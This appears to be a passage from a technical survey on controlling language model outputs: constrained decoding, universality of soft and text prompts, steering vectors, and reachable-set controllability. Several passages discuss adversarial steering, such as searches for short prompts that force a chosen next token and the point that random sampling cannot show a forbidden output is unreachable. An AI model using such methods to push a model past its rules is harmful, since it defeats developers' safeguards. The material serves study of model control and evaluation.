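Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on stories, with rules about length and required phrases. They combined a 7-billion-parameter language model with a hidden Markov model of about 2 billion parameters, and compared this system with GPT-4, which was given the rules only in its prompt. Ctrl-G followed the rules every time. When continuing a story, 92% of its texts followed the rules and were rated above 3 out of 5 for quality, compared with 56% for GPT-4. For passages inserted into the middle of a story,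 the figures were 79% and 24%. GPT-4's continuations had a higher average quality rating, 4.40 against 4.08, so its lower percentage came from breaking the rules.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates several texts in parallel. After each masked step, the method multiplies a text's weight by the share of probability on the tokens the mask allowed. From time to time it drops texts with low weights and copies those with high ones. Suppose nine of ten texts in the two-token example start with a and one starts with b. At the second token, the method multiplies the weight of each text starting with a by 0.01 and the weight of the one starting with b by 0.9. The nine aa texts now have a total weight of 0.09, against 0.9 for bb, which gives the correct 9% and 91%. But in 35% of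 runs all ten texts start with a, and reweighting can't recover bb. The method is exact only in the limit of many texts.

An advantage of this approach is that it can use checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token. Loula and colleagues ran unfinished programs to look for errors, for example, and simulated plans for a robot-like agent that stacks blocks. With ten parallel texts, they obtained the following scores:

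| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking with corrected weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Corrected weights, slow checks and resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The scores for molecules measure how drug-like they are, and the other scores are the share of answers that were correct. Data science has no entries for masking because the model already wrote grammatical code. Correcting the weights helped modestly in two tasks but not in the first. Most of the improvement came with the slow checks, which test more than grammar.

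Work from 2026 reduces the computation the correction needs or makes it more accurate. Dang and colleagues combined parallel texts with a hidden Markov model. With 16 texts, accuracy on function calls rose from 69.7% to 71.5% with a small model and 71.6% with a large one. Generation took 3 times as long as without constraints with the small model and 10 times as long with the large one.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small classifier once for each grammar. They let the model write 1,000 texts without a mask, record the state of the parser and lexer at every token, and label each text valid or invalid. The classifier learns to estimate $h$ from these records. The program multiplies the masked probabilities by these estimates, so forbidden tokens stay at zero. On 14 grammars for bit operations, this reduced the KL divergence, a measure of the difference from the correct distribution,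 to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under masking. A simple version took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results were mixed in a smaller test on four database queries, and plain masking was the most accurate on one.

Another option is to change the model. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar. A second, frozen model scores how well each output fits the input. On three tasks, the adapted model scored on average 9.8 points higher than a masked model that always picks the most probable token, using the same compute per output.

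### Rules that are easy to check but hard to follow

None of these methods computes $h$ exactly for an arbitrary language model, and a fast method that does is very unlikely to exist. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, considered the rule that a text must end at exactly position $L$. They constructed a model that writes random values for the variables of a Boolean formula, stops immediately if the values make the formula true, and otherwise writes one more token. The probability that it stops at the earlier position is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it means counting those assignments, which is #P-hard.

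The rule in this example is trivial, and the difficulty comes from the model. A mask can still enforce a fixed length on any model with a softmax output, although the resulting probabilities may be wrong. Lin and colleagues proved that for some other rules, even valid output cannot be guaranteed.

Their rule requires a text to consist of a Boolean formula followed by values that make it true. One of their formulas is

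$$(A_1 \lor \neg A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \neg A_4).$$

The formula is true if at least one condition in each bracket holds, where $\neg A_2$ means that $A_2$ is 0. The values 1101 satisfy it because $A_1 = 1$ makes both brackets true. The values 0101 make it false because all three conditions in the first bracket fail. Checking a finished text is quick even for very long formulas.

Suppose the model has just written the formula and must choose the first value. Of the 16 combinations, 11 satisfy the formula, and 8 of these start with 1. If all solutions are equally likely, the correct probability of a 1 is 8/11, or 73%. With 100 variables there are more than $10^{30}$ combinations, and every known method needs an exponential search in the worst cases.

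Even deciding whether the probability of a 1 is positive is hard. Given any formula $\varphi$, we can add a new variable in front and build a formula that is true if all its variables are 0, or if the new variable is 1 and the others satisfy $\varphi$. This formula always has a solution, but it has one starting with 1 exactly when $\varphi$ has a solution. A model with the correct next-token probabilities would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computer science.

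Lin and colleagues conclude that no compact model has these probabilities. A model is compact if its number of parameters and computing time grow at most polynomially with the length of the text. The proof assumes that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no circuits of polynomial size. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but most specialists believe it. Under the same assumption, no compact model can give positive probability to every valid text and no others, or approximate the correct probabilities to within any constant factor. More training data or computation does not help, because no compact model has weights that would produce the required probabilities.

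The same obstacle applies to a mask, because deciding whether 1 belongs to $c(x)$ after a formula requires solving the satisfiability problem. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a similar result for adding a rule to an existing model. If P ≠ NP, then for some efficient model and some efficiently checkable rule, no efficient left-to-right model produces exactly the original model's texts that satisfy the rule.

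As with parity, this limit does not contradict universal approximation, which allows a different network for each length. Here, though, the network's size must grow faster than any polynomial in the length. The limit also applies only to the worst case. Grammars such as JSON's do not cause this difficulty, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether most easily checked rules do.

One way around the limit is to let the model write hidden text first. There it can choose the values and write a formula that they satisfy, then repeat the values after the formula in the visible text. Every visible text is then valid, even though the model hasn't solved a hard problem. But this works only if the model may choose the formula. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a similar example with prime factors. A program can easily write a large number followed by its prime factors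 if it picks the factors first and multiplies them. If a user supplies the number, the program has to factor it. A model can use hidden text to search for an answer, but in the worst case the search may take far too long.

### Rules about meaning

Many important rules have no exact checker, even for finished texts. In Dang and colleagues' tests, the best method produced function calls that all followed the required format, but only about 72% called the right function with the right arguments. A request for the weather in Boston can be valid JSON even if the user asked about New York. Loula and colleagues' slow checks catch some such errors, but a program that runs without crashing can still compute the wrong result.

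Truth is even harder to enforce, because a checker would need access to the facts. A database or a trained classifier can stand in for such a checker, but the mask then enforces their gaps and mistakes too.

Enforcing a format can make answers less truthful. Suppose a model asked for someone's birthday gives "unknown" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 over dates. If the grammar requires a date, the mask removes "unknown" and the program always returns a date, probably a wrong one. Correcting the distortion does not help, because the correct distribution over valid responses also contains only dates. A developer can add "unknown" to the grammar, but whether the model uses it at the right times depends on what it has learned.

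## Steering a fixed transformer with a prompt

Masks and projection layers restrict what a network can output. Developers more often leave the network alone and put instructions in front of the user's input. The weights are then frozen, and one network has to serve for every target function. Write $[P, X]$ for a prompt $P$ followed by an input $X$, and count only the outputs at the positions of $X$. The two kinds of universality differ in the order of their quantifiers:

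- By choice of weights: for every target $f$ and every $\varepsilon$, there is a network $g$ with $\|g - f\| \leq \varepsilon$.
- By prompting: there is a network $g$ such that, for every target $f$ in the class, there is a prompt $P$ with $\|g([P, \cdot]) - f\| \leq \varepsilon$.

A prompt can be text or a soft prompt, which consists of freely chosen vectors that need not correspond to any words. Prefix-tuning inserts chosen vectors at every attention layer. Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, so anything soft prompts can't do, text can't do either. But soft prompts can do things that text can't, so theorems about what prompts can achieve don't necessarily apply to text when they are proved for vectors, as most of them are.

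### A prompt that picks a function from a list

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, 2023) showed that, for any tolerance, a single transformer can approximate every sequence-to-sequence function whose slope stays below a fixed bound, given the right soft prompt. The tolerance applies to the average error. The transformer's blocks are as narrow as those of Yun and colleagues, and the proof uses the same lookup table. Rounding leaves only finitely many functions, so Wang and colleagues number them, encode the desired function's number in the prompt, and look up the output for the prompt and input together.

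With two one-dimensional tokens and a grid width of 1/4, there are 16 rounded inputs and 16 rounded outputs, so there are at most $16^{16}$ functions, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. A prompt of 32 tokens with four possible values each can identify any of them. But the table needs an entry for every combination of function and input, or about $3 \times 10^{20}$ in total (fewer if the bound on the slope excludes many functions). The weights store all the behaviours, and the prompt only selects one. A smaller tolerance also requires a finer grid and therefore a different, deeper network.

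### One attention head

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that the behaviour can be stored in the prefix instead. Their network for a single input vector $x$ is one attention head, which computes approximately

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\lambda\, x \cdot a_k)\, f(a_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\lambda\, x \cdot a_k)}.$$

Here $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ are points in the input space. Each prefix vector holds $\lambda a_k$ in one group of coordinates and the target's value $f(a_k)$ in another. The fixed query and key weights act on the first group, and the fixed value weights act on the second. The output is an average of stored values, similar to the one Shi and Liao built into a network, but with the values stored in the prompt.

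The average should favour the stored points nearest to $x$, but a long vector can have a large dot product with $x$ even when it is far away. Petrov and colleagues therefore restrict $x$ and the $a_k$ to the unit sphere, where the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The constant $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weights fall off with distance. A point at cosine 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of a point at cosine 0.9 when $\lambda = 10$, and 22,000 times the weight when $\lambda = 100$.

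The theorem bounds the uniform error, and the transformer's depth does not depend on the tolerance $\varepsilon$, but the bound on the prefix length $N$ grows rapidly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For inputs on an $m$-dimensional sphere with $m \geq 8$, this bound is of order $\varepsilon^{-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)}$. When $m = 8$, that is $\varepsilon^{-378}$, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by more than $10^{113}$. If the developer can choose the weights, the number of parameters needed usually grows like $\varepsilon^{-m}$, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by 256 when $m = 8$. Petrov and colleagues say that their bound may be loose, and they leave open whether prompting is inherently less efficient than training.

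For sequences of $T$ tokens, they use $T + 2$ attention layers with one head each. The first two layers pack the whole sequence into a single number, roughly as alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324. The packing uses a version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which rewrites a continuous function of many variables as a continuous function of one such number. Each of the other $T$ layers then computes the output for one position. The depth grows with the sequence length but not with the accuracy, whereas the list of Wang and colleagues needs more layers for every improvement in accuracy.

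### Random weights and kernel regression

The head in that construction has specific weights, but Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that random weights also work. Their untrained network has one attention head and no feed-forward layer, and a soft prompt makes it perform kernel regression, a standard statistical method.

Kernel regression estimates an unknown function at $x$ from examples $(x_i, y_i)$ by averaging the $y_i$, with more weight on examples close to $x$:

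$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i(x)}, \qquad w_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets how far away an example can be and still affect the output. The prompt contains one vector $p_i$ for each example.

1. Expand the square in the exponent. As in Shi and Liao's network, the term $-\|x\|^2/2h^2$ cancels. What remains in the exponent is $x \cdot x_i/h^2 - \|x_i\|^2/2h^2$, which is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant.
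2. Append a 1 to the query, so that the network receives $(x, 1)$ padded with zeros. The attention score of $p_i$ is then also a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, whatever the weights are.
3. Require the two to agree. This gives one equation for each of the $d_{\text{in}}$ coordinates of $x$ and one for the constant.
4. Require the head to read the value $y_i$ from $p_i$, which gives one more equation.
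5. Solve these $d_{\text{in}} + 2$ linear equations for $p_i$, and take the shortest solution.

For a one-dimensional example with $x_i = 0.6$, $y_i = 3$ and $h = 0.5$, the dot products of $p_i$ with three fixed vectors from the weights must be 2.4, −0.72 and 3. The unknown vector $p_i$ has $d_h$ coordinates, where $d_h$ is the hidden dimension. If $d_h$ is at least $d_{\text{in}} + 2$ and the fixed vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists for every example. With Gaussian random weights and $d_h$ this large, the vectors are linearly independent with probability one.

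The remaining difference from kernel regression is that the query also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term to the average. Hsu and Lai add a constant $\beta$ to the scores of all the prompt vectors, which shrinks the unwanted term by a factor of $e^{\beta}$. In the example, a score of −0.72 becomes $\beta - 0.72$.

The prompted network is then about as accurate as kernel regression. For Hölder targets with exponent $\alpha$ on a smooth surface of dimension $k$, the mean squared error with $n$ prompt vectors is of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha + k)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\alpha = 1$ and $k = 2$, halving the root-mean-square error takes 16 times as many vectors. These errors are averaged over random examples and queries. The prompted network matches the kernel estimate uniformly over queries, but the estimate itself may be poor at some of them.

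Prompt length, vector size and hidden dimension trade off against each other. A longer prompt pays off only with a narrower bandwidth, and a narrower bandwidth means larger scores and so larger vectors. A larger hidden dimension spreads the same equations over more coordinates, which allows smaller vectors. In a fully random network it also increases the query's attention to itself, however, and then $\beta$ has to grow. For $\alpha = 1$ and $k = 2$, the bound on the size of the prompt vectors is of order

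$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{d_h} + \sqrt{d_h}.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants, this falls from 13 at $d_h = 10$ to 9 at $d_h = 34$, then rises to 32 at $d_h = 1{,}000$. Hsu and Lai measured the same pattern in their experiments.

They also tested the constructed prompts on a random smooth function on the sphere, with noisy examples and $d_h = 256$. Their errors were almost identical to those of ordinary kernel regression. When the embedding and readout were fixed and only the attention weights were random, prompts trained by gradient descent did slightly better than the constructed ones. In the fully random network, the formula produced a good prompt but training one failed completely, probably because the scores were too large for gradient methods. The usual way of searching for prompts can therefore miss a good prompt even when one is known to exist and has an explicit formula.

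### Programs in the prompt and in the embedding

A prompt can also contain a program. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer that can compute any computable function when given a suitable prompt written in a fixed finite alphabet. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, which may be arbitrarily long.

The prompt lists the instructions of a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Each instruction moves along a tape, writes a symbol, jumps to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halts. For example, three instructions find the next 0 on a tape: move right; if the symbol is 1, go back to the first instruction; halt. The transformer executes the list in its chain of thought, recording each step so that it can reconstruct the state of the tapes later. A computation of $t$ steps on a Turing machine takes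 on the order of $t \log t$ tokens. The construction assumes hard attention, exact arithmetic and decoding that always picks the top token.

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, put the program in the embedding matrix, which turns each input into a vector, instead of in the prompt. They show that, without feed-forward layers, one fixed transformer can exactly reproduce every transformer of a given smaller width with the same numbers of heads and layers, if the developer can choose the embedding. A transformer with random weights can again do this with probability one. In their experiments, training only the embedding gave perfect or nearly perfect accuracy at matching brackets and at a task that requires following a chain of references.

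The difficulty is the width of the embedding. A transformer with $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers has $H^L$ routes through it, one for each choice of a head in every layer, and the embedding has to hold separate information for each route. For 12 heads of size 64, 12 layers and inputs of 768 numbers, the construction needs vectors of about $8 \times 10^{15}$ numbers. Liu and colleagues also proved that any method that copies the target's attention weights needs a width above $H^{L/2}$, which is about 3 million here. With a single head, the width grows only in proportion to $L$. The result covers only the imitation of transformers of a limited size, so it is not universal approximation, and a user who can only type text has no access to the embedding.

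### What changes when the prompt is text

A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows only $V^k$ prompts of length $k$, so a fixed network can have at most $V^k$ behaviours with prompts of that length. This gives a lower bound on the prompt length needed to produce a given number of behaviours.

Take functions on the cube $[0,1]^3$ with slope at most 2, and ask for a uniform error below 0.05. Divide the cube into $20^3 = 8{,}000$ cells, and put a bump of height 0.05 in each cell, pointing either up or down. This gives $2^{8000}$ functions. Any two of them differ by 0.1 somewhere, so no single behaviour can be within the tolerance of both. Each function needs a prompt of its own, and therefore

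$$V^k \geq 2^{8000}, \qquad k \geq \frac{8000}{\log_2 V}.$$

For $V = 50{,}000$ this is at least 513 tokens. Halving the tolerance raises it to about 4,100, and using ten variables at the original tolerance raises it to about $7 \times 10^{11}$. The bound holds for every network, regardless of size or training, because it comes only from counting prompts.

Soft prompts escape this count because a single real number can have unlimited digits. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses this to reduce the number of soft tokens. It puts a special activation function in the first layer, with which networks of a fixed size can approximate any continuous function. The extra precision then has to be in the digits of the vectors, so text gains nothing comparable. Petrov and colleagues point out that text can spell out a soft prompt digit by digit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries,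 each token can encode 4.7 decimal digits. But the network must be able to decode the digits, and there is no evident reason why training on ordinary text would produce that ability.

A finite vocabulary can rule out universal approximation by prompting. In a single attention layer with no mask and no positional encoding, the order of the prompt has no effect, so the prompt affects the output only through how often each of the $V$ tokens occurs relative to the rest of the input. A prompt of any length therefore controls only $V$ numbers, which is too few to bring the outputs at more than $V$ different queries close to every combination of values. With positional encodings, the same token has a different vector at each position, so a longer prompt supplies new vectors and this obstacle disappears.

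Vector size is another obstacle. The square of the largest vector length limits how fast an attention head's output can change with the query, no matter how many tokens the prompt has. The single-head constructions therefore need larger and larger prompt vectors as the tolerance shrinks or the target gets steeper. Word vectors come from a fixed table, so they cannot be enlarged to meet this need.

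Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied how the effect of a text prompt on a fixed transformer depends on the prompt's length. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its effect on the average loss per token becomes negligible. If it is much longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to all queries with the same length and the same last token. Both happen because attention is spread across more tokens as the text grows. If all attention scores are between −1 and 1, a 500-token instruction followed by 100,000 tokens of text gets at most 3.7% of a head's attention, and a 20-token question after a 10,000-token prompt gets at most 1.5%. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's length avoid both problems, at least in some transformers. The lengths at which the problems appear depend on the weights, and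 larger attention scores can keep more of the attention on the prompt as the text grows.

A suitable prompt may also be hard to find. Yu, Liu and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given transformer has a prompt of limited length that achieves a given loss on a task, even if the task is a single question with a single answer. One can test a proposed prompt by running the model, but no efficient method can find a suitable prompt in every case where one exists unless P = NP.

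A prompt that works on test questions may not work on others. In the bound given by Yu, Liu and colleagues, the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, about 890,000 questions are enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that the success rate on the test set is within 0.1 of the true rate. This bound covers the worst case over all prompts of that length, including one tuned to the test set. A developer who writes the prompt first and tests it afterwards needs far fewer questions.

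### What no prefix can do within a layer

Some limits apply to soft prompts as well. For a given token, let $c$ be the output of an attention head without a prefix. With a prefix, the head returns

$$(1 - \alpha)\, c + \alpha\, p,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix and $p$ is the weighted average of the prefix's values. The prefix therefore cannot change the relative attention among the content tokens. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix takes half the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first token still counts twice as much as the second. Petrov and colleagues recall this result from their own earlier work, in which they also found experimentally that prefix-tuning could not teach a model completely new tasks.

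The result holds within one layer. The prefix changes the layer's output vectors, and the next layer computes its attention scores from them, so attention patterns can shift in later layers.

Wang and colleagues proved that for some pairs of examples, no prompt of any length can make a one-layer network reproduce both. Suppose two inputs end in the same token. The prefix's average $p$ at that token is the same for both, because it depends only on the prefix and the token. If the required attention outputs are $z_1$ and $z_2$, then $p$ must lie on the ray from $c_1$ through $z_1$ and on the ray from $c_2$ through $z_2$. In three or more dimensions, two rays usually don't intersect. For example, if $c_1 = (0,0,0)$, $z_1 = (1,0,0)$, $c_2 = (0,0,1)$ and $z_2 = (0,1,1)$, the third coordinate of $p$ would have to be 0 on the first ray and 1 on the second.

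The original proof assumes a single head, weight matrices of full rank and a feed-forward layer that is not too strong. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the last assumption and extends the result to several heads (provided that the vectors have enough coordinates) and to approximate outputs. These results don't contradict Petrov and colleagues' proof that a single head is universal, because that proof covers only functions that treat each token by itself. In that proof, the weights block all attention between content tokens, and the context $c$ drops out.

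Meyer and colleagues extended the counting argument to soft prompts in deeper networks with arbitrary weights. Suppose all vectors have length at most $r$ and the network magnifies differences by at most a factor $L$. Two prompts that differ by less than $\varepsilon/L$ then give outputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other, so a soft prompt also has only finitely many distinguishable values. With $r = 1$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their bound implies that each prompt vector can determine at most about 3.6 output vectors. Beyond that ratio, prompts can produce only a vanishing share of the possible output combinations.

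They also proved a ceiling of order $(2Lr)^d$ examples that holds however long the prompt is. For the same $L$ and $r$ and vectors of 512 numbers, this ceiling has nearly 1,700 digits. That is much too high to explain why models get worse with long contexts, although they present it as an explanation. Only the linear limit could matter in practice.

### Prompts as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes in Bayesian terms another way that training limits prompts. If a model trained on sequences from many tasks predicts them as well as possible, it behaves as if it assigned each task a probability and updated these probabilities with every token. A prompt is evidence that shifts the probabilities towards some tasks.

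Their example is a model trained on tosses of coins whose bias varies uniformly between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $N$ tosses, the ideal prediction for heads is $(h+1)/(N+2)$. A long prompt in which 20% of the tosses are heads is enough to adapt this model to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

Now suppose the target is a mixture of two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The correct probability of another head is 0.68 after one head and 0.80 after ten heads in a row, since no coin in the mixture has a higher bias. The unprompted model gives 0.67 and 0.92. A prompt of two heads and two tails improves the second figure to 0.81 but worsens the first to 0.57. No prompt made of tosses gets both right, because it always leaves the model with a single-peaked distribution over the bias, while the target's distribution has two peaks.

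The other limit is that a prompt cannot steer the model to a task that is absent from the training data and requires different behaviour from every task in it. The prompt serves as evidence about which task to perform, and evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. This limit is hard to apply to a large language model because nobody can list the tasks in its training text.

Genewein and colleagues tested the coin example on small transformers and on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads tokens one at a time. A soft prompt of six vectors made the model's predictions optimal for the single coin and outperformed all 64 possible sequences of six tosses. Soft prompts could even turn untrained networks into good predictors, which is consistent with Hsu and Lai's theorem. But for a network trained on uniform coins, soft prompting did not make predictions optimal for the two-coin mixture,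 whereas changing the weights could. This result comes from experiments on small networks, and Genewein and colleagues leave open what soft prompts can achieve in general.

### Adding vectors to the activations

A developer with access to a model's activations, the columns that pass from one block to the next, can also add a vector $v$ to them. A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, such as polite and rude ones.

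The effect of adding a fixed vector $v$ is easiest to calculate after the last block. If no normalisation follows, the token scores change from $W_u e$ to $W_u e + W_u v$, so each token's score shifts by the same amount in every context. If this raises one token's score by 2 relative to another's, the odds of the first over the second are multiplied by about 7.4, whatever they were before. Steering at this point can therefore make a word less likely in every context, but it cannot make a model refuse only harmful requests.

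If the developer adds $v$ earlier in the network, later blocks can make its effect depend on the context. But on long enough inputs there are still yes-or-no rules that no steering vector can produce, whichever layers the developer adds it to. Adding $v$ to every column after a block is the same as adding it to the offset $b_2$ in that block's feed-forward layer, so the steered model is an ordinary transformer of the same size with different offsets. The bound of Dooley and colleagues on the VC dimension therefore applies to it. For inputs of $n$ tokens this bound grows like $n^4$, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. Unlike a prompt, which can get longer when the target is more complicated, the steering vectors have a fixed number of coordinates.

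Within an attention layer, a prefix moves each token's output towards $p$, much as a steering vector would. But the distance depends on the token, whereas a steering vector moves all the outputs equally.

Steering vectors can also put a model into states that no text produces. There are only countably many finite texts, so if $v$ is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a text produces. Tests with text prompts, however many, therefore do not cover a model that its developer steers in this way.

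### What carries over to a trained model

The positive theorems use weights that are chosen to suit the proof or drawn at random, rather than learned in training. Petrov and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that training on real data would produce their construction for sequences. They suggest that prompts work in practice by changing how a model processes single tokens, while the model still mixes information between tokens using attention patterns learned in training. On this view, a prompt can teach a new task only if the task needs no new attention pattern.

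Hsu and Lai's condition is easier to meet because it requires only that certain vectors be linearly independent. But a head of size 64 can satisfy it only for queries with at most 63 coordinates, because its query and key weights reduce every token to 64 numbers. Their theorem also covers a network consisting of a single attention layer, and it needs soft prompts, which chatbot users cannot enter.

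The negative results also differ in how widely they apply. The count of $V^k$ behaviours applies to every model. The ray argument applies only to a single layer, and the Bayesian limits apply to a model to the extent that it predicts its training data optimally.

If a trained model were universal by prompting, then for every rule there would be a prompt that makes the model break it. Petrov and colleagues raise this concern and ask whether anyone could then prevent a transformer from behaving undesirably. They leave open which functions a given pretrained transformer can approximate with a prefix.

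## Which outputs a given model can be made to produce

A developer with a trained model needs to know which outputs the model can and cannot be prompted to produce. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system over time, has standard definitions for both.

### Reachable sets and controllability

Let $x_0$ be the text already in the model's context, $\mathcal{U}$ the set of inputs a user may enter, and $y_t$ the output after $t$ steps. The output can be the reply itself or a measurement of it, such as its length. The reachable set from $x_0$ contains every output that some sequence of inputs produces:

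$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, y : y_t = y \text{ for some } u_0, \ldots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \,\}.$$

A model is controllable on a target set of outputs if every output in the set is reachable from every starting context. A weaker definition requires this only for a stated share of contexts, such as 90%. Suppose the target set is {yes, no}. If a user can get either answer from an empty context, but only "no" from a context containing an instruction to refuse every request, the model is not controllable on that set.

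*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) counts changes to a model's weights and activations, as well as prompts, among the inputs that can steer it.

If the program samples its tokens, every text has a positive probability, so every text is reachable in the weakest sense. Useful definitions therefore assume greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, or set a minimum probability. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that if no prompt produces a text under greedy decoding, no prompt gives it more than a 50% chance under sampling. This is because each token in a text with a probability above 50% must itself have a probability above 50%, given the prompt and the tokens before it, so greedy decoding would pick it.

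### Early formulations

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply these ideas to language models, in *Taming AI Bots*. They considered only "meaningful" sentences, those that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. They called a model controllable if every meaningful sentence has some starting input that makes the model produce it with probability close to 1. They proved that a user can control the last few tokens only if the model's next-token function is surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Control is guaranteed if the function is also one-to-one in a suitable sense.

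They assumed without proof that trained models meet these conditions, so their conclusion that chatbots are controllable depends on that assumption. They inferred from it that a skilled adversary could steer a chatbot into any state, and that a designer could alter the sampling step to keep it out of unwanted states.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for short prompts that, placed before a Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens, make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. With prompts of at most ten tokens, they succeeded more than 97% of the time for the token that actually follows the passage in Wikipedia, in all three models they tested (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b). For the 75 tokens that the model itself rated most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. For tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, they succeeded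 only 46% of the time with Falcon-7b, although some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. These percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists.

They also proved a limit for a single attention layer. As with a prefix, an attention head's output at a given token is a mixture of $c$, the output without the prompt, and an average of the prompt's values. Split $c$ into a part that points along the target output and a part $c_\perp$ that is perpendicular to it. To hit the target exactly, the prompt has to cancel $c_\perp$. Let $g$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the context tokens, $s$ the highest score that a prompt token can get, and $v$ the greatest length of its value vector. Then $k$ prompt tokens cannot reach the target if

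$$\|c_\perp\| > \frac{k\, e^{s}\, v}{g}.$$

For 20 context tokens with scores of 0, $g$ is 20. With $s = v = 1$, the right-hand side is $0.136k$, so cancelling a $c_\perp$ of length 0.5 takes at least four prompt tokens. The bound weakens as the prompt gets longer, and it does not extend to a stack of layers.

### Estimating a reachable set by sampling

A search for one output at a time cannot map a whole reachable set. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate the set from random conversations. They describe a dialogue by

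$$x_t = \phi(x_{t-1}, \ldots, x_0;\; u_{t-1}, \ldots, u_0), \qquad y_t = h(x_t).$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting context, $x_t$ is the model's reply in turn $t$, and the $u$'s are the user's messages. The function $\phi$ is the model together with its decoding rule, and $h$ is a program that measures some property of the reply. The method treats $\phi$ as a black box, so it works for any model.

A property such as formality can take any value between 0 and 1, but there are only finitely many replies of limited length, so the model can't produce every value exactly. Cheng and colleagues therefore count a value as reached if a reply's value is within a tolerance of it. They divide the range into $N$ bins as wide as the tolerance, draw $m$ random inputs from a fixed distribution, run the conversation for each, and record which bins the replies fall into.

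The number of samples needed follows from a short calculation. Consider only bins that a random input hits with probability at least $p$.

1. One sample misses such a bin with probability at most $1-p$, so all $m$ samples miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$.
2. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the probability of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$.
3. This is at most $\delta$ if $m$ is large enough, and hitting $N$ bins takes at least $N$ samples, so the requirement is

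$$m \;\geq\; \max\!\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

For formality with a tolerance of 0.1, $N = 10$. With $\delta = p = 0.05$, the second term is $\log(0.005)/\log(0.95) = 103.3$, so 104 samples are enough. Cheng and colleagues tested the guarantee on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, by comparing 200 runs of the procedure with an estimate from 10,000 replies. It held, and about 40 samples would have been enough in that case.

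The guarantee covers only outputs that the chosen inputs produce fairly often. If one random input in a thousand produces an output in a given bin, 104 samples will miss that bin 90% of the time. Lowering $p$ to 0.001 raises the number of samples required to 5,296. No number of random samples can rule out an output that only one carefully written prompt produces. The method can therefore show which outputs ordinary requests produce, but not that a forbidden output is impossible to produce.

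To estimate controllability, Cheng and colleagues repeat the procedure from many random starting contexts and keep only the bins that turn up for all of them. For a target of 90% of contexts and an overall confidence of 95%, ten bins require 60 contexts with 210 conversations each, or 12,600 conversations in total. If a bin turns up for fewer than 90% of contexts, the chance of keeping it is below $0.9^{60}$, or 0.18%. The test is so strict that even a bin that turns up for 95% of contexts has only a 4.6% chance of being kept, so a bin's absence from the final set does not show that most contexts fail to reach it.

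### Results for small models

In the main experiment, the user asks for a story with a percentage of formality chosen at random between 0 and 100. A neural classifier scores the reply. In each later turn, the program sends the model feedback on whether the text was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and measured scores. The starting contexts are conversation openings unrelated to formality.

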